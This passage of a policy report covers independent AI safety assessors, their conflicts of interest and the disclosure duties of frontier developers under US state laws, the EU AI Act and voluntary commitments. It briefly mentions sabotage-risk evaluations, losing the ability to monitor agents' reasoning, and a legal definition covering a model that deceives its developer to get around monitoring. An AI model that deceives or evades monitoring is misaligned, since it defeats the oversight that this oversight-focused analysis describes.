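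Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that factories mostly cleaned up only if they could expect a severe penalty from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

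The finding about emissions is weaker than the one about false readings because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

### What carries over to AI

Many auditors in Gujarat filed false readings when their clients chose and paid them, even though they risked losing their licences. This is probably the experiment's most useful result for AI, because several proposals for AI auditing rely on licences. The comparison between auditors working under both systems also suggests that an assessor's good character is not enough protection.

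The experiment can't show which of the four changes was responsible for the results, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings would be a weak incentive if auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. It would therefore be a mistake to expect the same benefit from an AI assessor who only declines a fee.

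AI assessments are also much harder to check. The law sets a numerical limit on the density of particles in a chimney, and a second engineer can measure that density again ten days later. METR's conclusion that a model poses a "very low" risk of sabotage can't be measured again in this way. Another assessor could repeat a sample of the tests behind it, but only if the company kept the same model available. In the Hugging Face inquiry, even the original assessors couldn't run the model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

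Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment each year, all with the same kind of certification. Only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations exist worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and they specialise. A random draw could assign biosecurity experts to inspect a company's monitoring software. Assessors also need time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this is costly, as in financial auditing.

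Finally, the auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. More accurate reports changed what factories did because the worst polluters feared penalties. An honest report on an AI company might not change what the company does if nobody who reads it can impose a penalty.

At least one of these differences favors AI assessors. The Gujarat auditors were private firms competing on price, whereas METR is a nonprofit whose stated mission is to find and publish evidence of risk. The 29% rate of false readings is not an estimate of how often AI assessors mislead people.

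### Licensed verifiers and credit ratings

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed a market of "independent verification organisations". The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. A developer that joined voluntarily and earned a certificate would get partial protection from liability. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023.

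This arrangement is attractive because specialists would handle the technical questions and compete to measure safety better, while elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that it could protect the facts from the political decisions based on them.

In July 2026 the policy analyst Keller Scholl compared the plan to the use of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. If the agency's analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government certification, just as Fathom's verifiers would. But a strict agency would have lost its share of a booming market, while a lenient one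 gained business immediately and faced any penalty perhaps a decade later, when it would be too small to threaten the agency's survival.

Scholl expects AI verifiers to face the same choice, and so to apply the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and price. Customers might not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because they will be inside it. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

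Research on credit ratings supports the comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared a rating agency paid by debt issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The Gujarat results also support Scholl, because those auditors too risked losing their certification.

Scholl's case is weaker on reputation. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers after failing to expose the energy company's fraud, so the market does sometimes punish a bad auditor severely. Scholl replies that governments have since avoided letting large accounting firms collapse, because so few are left. The penalty can also be mild, as when the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000.

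Scholl also argues that random assignment, which people discussed as a remedy for the rating agencies, would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. This doesn't quite follow, because Gujarat's auditors couldn't compete for clients under the new system, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A government could reward AI verifiers in the same way if it had a reliable method of scoring their accuracy. Governments don't yet have one, so Scholl's objection holds in practice for now.

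### Taking money and refusing it

Leading assessors have different policies on taking money from AI companies. METR takes none, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. It depends on foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

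METR accepts substantial free use of AI companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. Without it, METR would have to pay for that use or do less work. METR also benefits from early access to unreleased models, which it couldn't buy. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that access to non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to keep its relationship with AI companies cordial. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people working on the project had close personal relationships with company staff.

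METR's conflict-of-interest policy balances potential bias against the skills an assessment needs. Some compromise is unavoidable in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety and then on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies.

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo Research generally charges its clients a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators should be able to build a lasting industry. Apollo refuses work in which payment depends on the result, and it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of the work on that company.

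These rules exclude the crudest conflicts but don't deal with repeat business, which caused the trouble in Gujarat and among the rating agencies. An assessor paid the same for a harsh report as for a mild one can still worry about whether the company will come back. METR's arrangement removes the fee, but METR also wants to be invited back. Assessors that take donations instead face donors' expectations. Donors who pay for warnings about AI may prefer an assessor who finds something to warn about, although this bias would at least run in the opposite direction from the company's.

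SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no money from others, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. It keeps control of its methods and interpretation, and it doesn't let developers redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. It also keeps some test questions private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the questions outsiders have seen. When publication is appropriate, it issues its own report alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context.

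SecureBio's published principles are stronger on independence than its contract for reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, which requires Anthropic's approval for publication. The two don't strictly conflict, because the principles cover tests of models and the content of SecureBio's public reports, and don't guarantee that every report becomes public.

Larger conflicts arise when an assessor also sells the company's products. The consulting firm Accenture is working with Anthropic on evaluations, and under a separate business relationship it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron. Koivula and Tlaie recall that it earned millions in consulting fees from the company while auditing it. The similarity doesn't prove that Accenture's evaluators will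 be lenient, but readers of their findings should know about the other business relationship.

### A standard written by assessors

Several assessors have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio helped write the standard, and METR's *Careers* page lists it among METR's contributions.

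The standard, as SecureBio applies it, has five parts: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom to choose and interpret the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. An assessor publishes answers to a list of questions about its own conflicts of interest and the conditions of the evaluation.

The AEF-1 standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and, by its own account in the disclosure that NPR quotes, ended up with four. The standard didn't get SecureBio the time it needed, but it gave readers a figure to compare with the four days. Readers had no such figure for METR's test of o3 in 2025.

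Assessors can achieve only so much by setting standards for themselves. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An assessor who insisted on 20 days might lose the work to one who accepted 10, or the company might release the model untested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies have all the bargaining power and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

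Regulators may set rules for the assessors too. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help its AI Office work out how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under the EU's code of practice.

### Money and a common fund

The companies have bargaining power partly because they are much larger than their assessors. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder. Koivula and Tlaie put the yearly capital spending of top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion in mid-2025, and it has risen a good deal since. AVERI's target was less than 0.1% of the lower figure.

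The assessors also rely on a fairly small group of donors. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI. AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR refuses. Brundage regards those gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. That may be true, but outsiders can trust METR's rule more easily because they don't have to judge donors' motives.

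Koivula and Tlaie propose that the companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. The most basic kind of audit is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000, so even the smallest contribution would cover at least 16 audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set the criteria for assessors. Assessors would rotate off each company after a fixed period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

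The plan resembles Gujarat's, with a central pool and an outside party making the assignments, but it lacks the repeated readings and the bonus for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to launch the fund, which is awkward because the Forum is the developers' own industry body. A voluntary fund could also lose its money if the companies disliked the assessors it chose. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a useful safeguard: no single funder should be indispensable to an assessor, and AI companies should hold no seats on its board.

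| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who controls access next time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's usual system | The factory | The factory | The factory, by rehiring | The auditor, who files with the regulator |
| Gujarat's experimental system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Researchers and the regulator | The auditor, who files with the regulator |
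| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR's donors; free tokens from companies | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| Fathom's licensed verifiers | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | The developer, by rehiring | Depends on the rules |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Developers, unless the terms guarantee access | Depends on the terms |

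A developer that can no longer choose its assessor could still give the new one only four days and a few documents. Even a well-designed fund would therefore need binding terms of access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also influence an assessor through its own employees, who know which records matter and where the problems are. Three dismissals at OpenAI drew attention to this in autumn 2026. On 1 October, Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* that OpenAI had dismissed the staff over information that had allegedly gone to an outside safety group. The three employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety or alignment.

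Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he said OpenAI had told him only verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody had told him what he had said wrong or when, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

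Balesni, who had also worked on the inquiry, gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the three researchers' joint letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

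OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, OpenAI said the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside assessors, and said it was finalising contracts with them.

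The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI gave no details of the violations, which is normal for an employer but makes its account impossible to check. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, and they have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. OpenAI's wording suggests that contact with an assessor was at least part of its case. METR may know what Korbak told it but declined to comment. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists relationships with AI companies among the information its confidentiality policy covers.

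The effect on other employees depends less on which account is true. Even if OpenAI was fully justified, its remaining staff would know that colleagues who worked closely with METR had lost their jobs, and they would not know exactly what was permitted. A cautious engineer would answer an assessor's questions literally and volunteer nothing. The assessor would then miss remarks that would show which logs to request, and the report could be accurate but incomplete even if the company cut nothing from it. The three researchers' letter warned of a similar chilling effect. A clear written rule on what staff may tell assessors would reduce it, whatever the three had done.

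Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so the worst of what they feared did not happen. But the terms OpenAI announced that month still restrict which employees Apollo Research and Transluce can talk to.

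## What must developers disclose, and what have they promised?

No American law in force requires developers to give outside assessors access, so OpenAI could largely set its own terms for assessors in November 2026. Laws do require developers to publish certain documents and report certain events, and companies have publicly made further promises. Anyone recording a company's conduct has to start from these duties and promises to know whether a document is late.

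### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the act's duties fall only on large developers. Brundage and colleagues defined frontier models by capability, so a company that matched the best models with less computing power would be a frontier developer under their definition but not under the act.

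The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

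A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, the security of its unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. It is therefore harder for the state to show that a company has broken a vague framework than a precise one.

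The second public document is a transparency report, due before or at release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that invited no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. A system card with the required information is enough.

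A company does not have to produce a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

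Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report a theft until someone is harmed. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

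Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general enforces the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

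The act protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. This protection does not cover reports to outside assessors such as METR.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet require anything of developers in early December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements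 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring the act close to California's law.

New York's thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, also requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, in almost the same words as California's law. Incident reports are due sooner than in California. According to PolicyRisk, developers have 72 hours from when they determine or reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also give the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

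A dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The department can write further rules, so companies' duties may grow without another vote in the legislature. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements and help pay for the law's administration. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

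### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an audit, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's law and adds an annual independent audit of every large developer, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's disclosure rules and its own framework. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

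The auditor then writes a signed report on the company's internal controls, any material departures from the rules, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This comes close to an audit in the full sense used by Brundage and colleagues, except that the company writes much of the standard itself.

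Auditors are also only partly independent. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company still picks and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, much like the factories under Gujarat's usual system.

The state may not see much more of the audit reports than the public does. The act guarantees the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only a redacted copy, and lets the company redact the version it shows them on request too, although National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the full reports as going to both. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records law, which suggests that legislators expected the state to hold some, but no clause requires the company to provide one.

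Lawyers also differ over when the other duties begin. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review says transparency reports and incident reports start in 2028, but the act sets that year only for the framework and the audit. As worded, it requires a report from a developer that releases a frontier model or discovers a critical safety incident in 2027. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's.

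### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, into law on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

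SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations" with government credentials, similar to an idea Fathom has promoted. A developer that commissions an audit may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at frontier developers, but for now the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI remain voluntary.

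### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models and imposes heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold.

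The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

All providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Most of the other information goes to the Commission's AI Office or to businesses that build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's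 maximum for one violation.

The act is brief about how to meet the safety duties, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework and to give the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The AI Office receives these documents unredacted. Companies need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

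Incident reports under the chapter are due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signatories must report a serious security breach even if nobody is injured, so the chapter covers thefts of model weights that California's law leaves out. The chapter also commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none.

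The European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories to the EU code of practice had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers was on it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

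Meta must comply with the law even though it declined to sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider that doesn't adhere to the code must demonstrate compliance through other means. Such a provider gives up legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A record should therefore distinguish Meta's refusal to sign the code from a refusal to make the disclosures the act requires. Outsiders have no published timetable against which to check Meta's "other means."

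### The duties in one table

The EU column combines the AI Act with the safety chapter, and marks the parts that bind only signatories.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
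| Who has the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Due to the public | Framework; transparency report by release | Much as in California | As in California, plus redacted audit report | Training-data summary; signatories publish safety summaries where necessary |
| Due to the regulator | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly | Internal-use summaries, quarterly | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly; redacted audit report | Technical documents on request; signatories' frameworks and model reports |
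| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay; signatories, 2 to 15 days |
| Redaction | Allowed in published documents, with reasons | Much as in California | As in California | None in signatories' reports to the AI Office; allowed in public summaries |
| Outside assessment | Reported, not required | Reported, not required | Annual audit | Signatories must use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
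| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The federal bill

A proposed federal law could replace much of what this table lists for the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with several colleagues on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers.

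Licensed verification organisations would carry out the reviews. Fathom (2026) welcomed this because the bill would turn its own proposal into national law, but it wanted the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The bill remains a proposal. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Until Congress acts, the dates to record are those in the state laws.

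### The promises made in Seoul

Companies promised to publish safety frameworks before any of these laws required it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among them. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The companies agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This goes further than the state laws, which require a company to disclose its thresholds and follow its own framework but don't prescribe a point at which it must stop. However, each company chooses its own threshold and can later revise it, which weakens the commitment.

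The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promised to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing their models, "if at all". As under California's law, a company can keep this promise by disclosing that no outsider was involved.

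### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is newer and has fewer signatories. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their reasons aren't public, so "did not sign" is the accurate entry for both companies.

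The signatories accepted four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the whole system. The committee will receive the auditor's reports, but none of these commitments requires the company to publish them.

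The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a turn towards light regulation only months after the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to scrutinize frontier models before release.

A meeting on 3 December added deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to hire their auditors, form their internal teams and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. The minimum standards for controls and the board committee's first review of compliance have the same target date, 31 January 2027, but according to CNA the companies "will aim" to hold the review by then, which makes that deadline softer than the others.

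Outsiders can check the announcement themselves, but they can check the hiring only if the company names its auditor. The wording allows that auditor to be an accounting firm, a specialist such as METR, or an assessor the company already works with. The deadline applies only to hiring the auditor, not to any findings.

The voluntary commitments of seven large developers differ as follows:

| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord, 2026 |
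|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Founder attended, did not sign |

A company that signed all three isn't necessarily more open than one that signed two, because the Accord asks for internal controls and audits, and most of what the Code's safety chapter calls for goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

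### Duties to the public and duties to a regulator

When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, anyone can look for the transparency report on its website, check whether it has the required summaries, and save a dated copy. Anyone can also see if the report appears two weeks after the release, or if the developer changes its framework without giving a justification. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the developer follows its framework, even though the document is public.

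Outsiders can't make the same check on reports to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from their public records laws. California and Illinois also let a company propose its own timetable for the summaries, so an outsider may not know when one is due. If the public hasn't heard of an incident report from a company, the company may have had no incident, reported one on time, or broken the law.

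Some of this secrecy is useful because a company may be franker with an office that can't publish what it reads. A regulator can also ask follow-up questions and go to court, so a confidential report may do more for accountability in Bovens' sense than a public one.

Regulators can later publish some information that developers don't make public. From January 2029, Illinois will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the data will be anonymised and combined, so readers will learn roughly how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them. In Europe, the AI Office can see whether a signatory submitted its model report before the model went on sale and judge the report's quality, but public documents usually don't show whether the report was submitted at all.

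## How can disclosures, delays and refusals be recorded over time?

A disclosure record is a dated log of what a company was due or asked to disclose and what it did. Anyone can keep one in a spreadsheet, but it is harder to make it reproducible, so that a second person working from the same duties and documents makes the same entries. Companies edit documents after publishing them, replace old promises with new ones, and answer some questions while ignoring others. A log that holds only the current version of each document will miss most of this.

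### What an entry contains

Each entry starts with the duty or request, quoted word for word in the log, and the source and version it comes from. It then gives the due date, what appeared and when, the location of an archived copy, and a code for the outcome. The company's explanation deserves a field too, because it can change the code. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and an entry for that case might look like this, with the duty shortened here:

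| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a report on each major new model more powerful than the state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial tests |
| Source and version | White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 |
| Due date | 25 March 2025 (inferred from the release date) |
| What appeared and when | Six-page model card, 16 April 2025; longer report, late June 2025 |
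| Company's explanation | On 2 April, Google said model cards and more safety information were "forthcoming" |
| Archived copy | Cards of 16 April and 9 May 2025 |
| Code | Partial, and 22 days late |

The due date is the least certain field in this entry. The White House commitments, as quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), list what a report should cover but give no deadline. The recorder has to choose one, and the release date is reasonable because people could use the model from then on. However, Google called the release a "preview" and planned, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), to publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. On that schedule, the report was not yet due in April. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment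 the public gets access, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). California's law now avoids most of this dispute by requiring a transparency report before or at release.

The recorder should save each document on the day it appears and compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A second copy in a public web archive lets others check the recorder's work. In its Gemini model card of 16 April, Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". That sentence is missing from the same paragraph in the 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). A copy of the April card survives on an unrelated website, but a recorder can't rely on someone else having saved one.

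Some documents don't give a full date. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives only "February 2026", which doesn't show whether Google published the card with the model or several days later. Only someone who checked Google's site on the day of release could tell.

News reports are useful for finding cases, but they often get dates slightly wrong. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) dates xAI's draft safety framework to "the AI Seoul Summit in February". The Seoul summit was in May 2024, and the summit in February 2025 was in Paris. Nolan dates the Seoul summit to February 2024. Anyone who copied either date would get the length of a delay wrong by months.

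### Nine codes

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| On time | Everything the duty or request calls for appeared by the due date |
| Late | Everything appeared, but after the due date; record the number of days |
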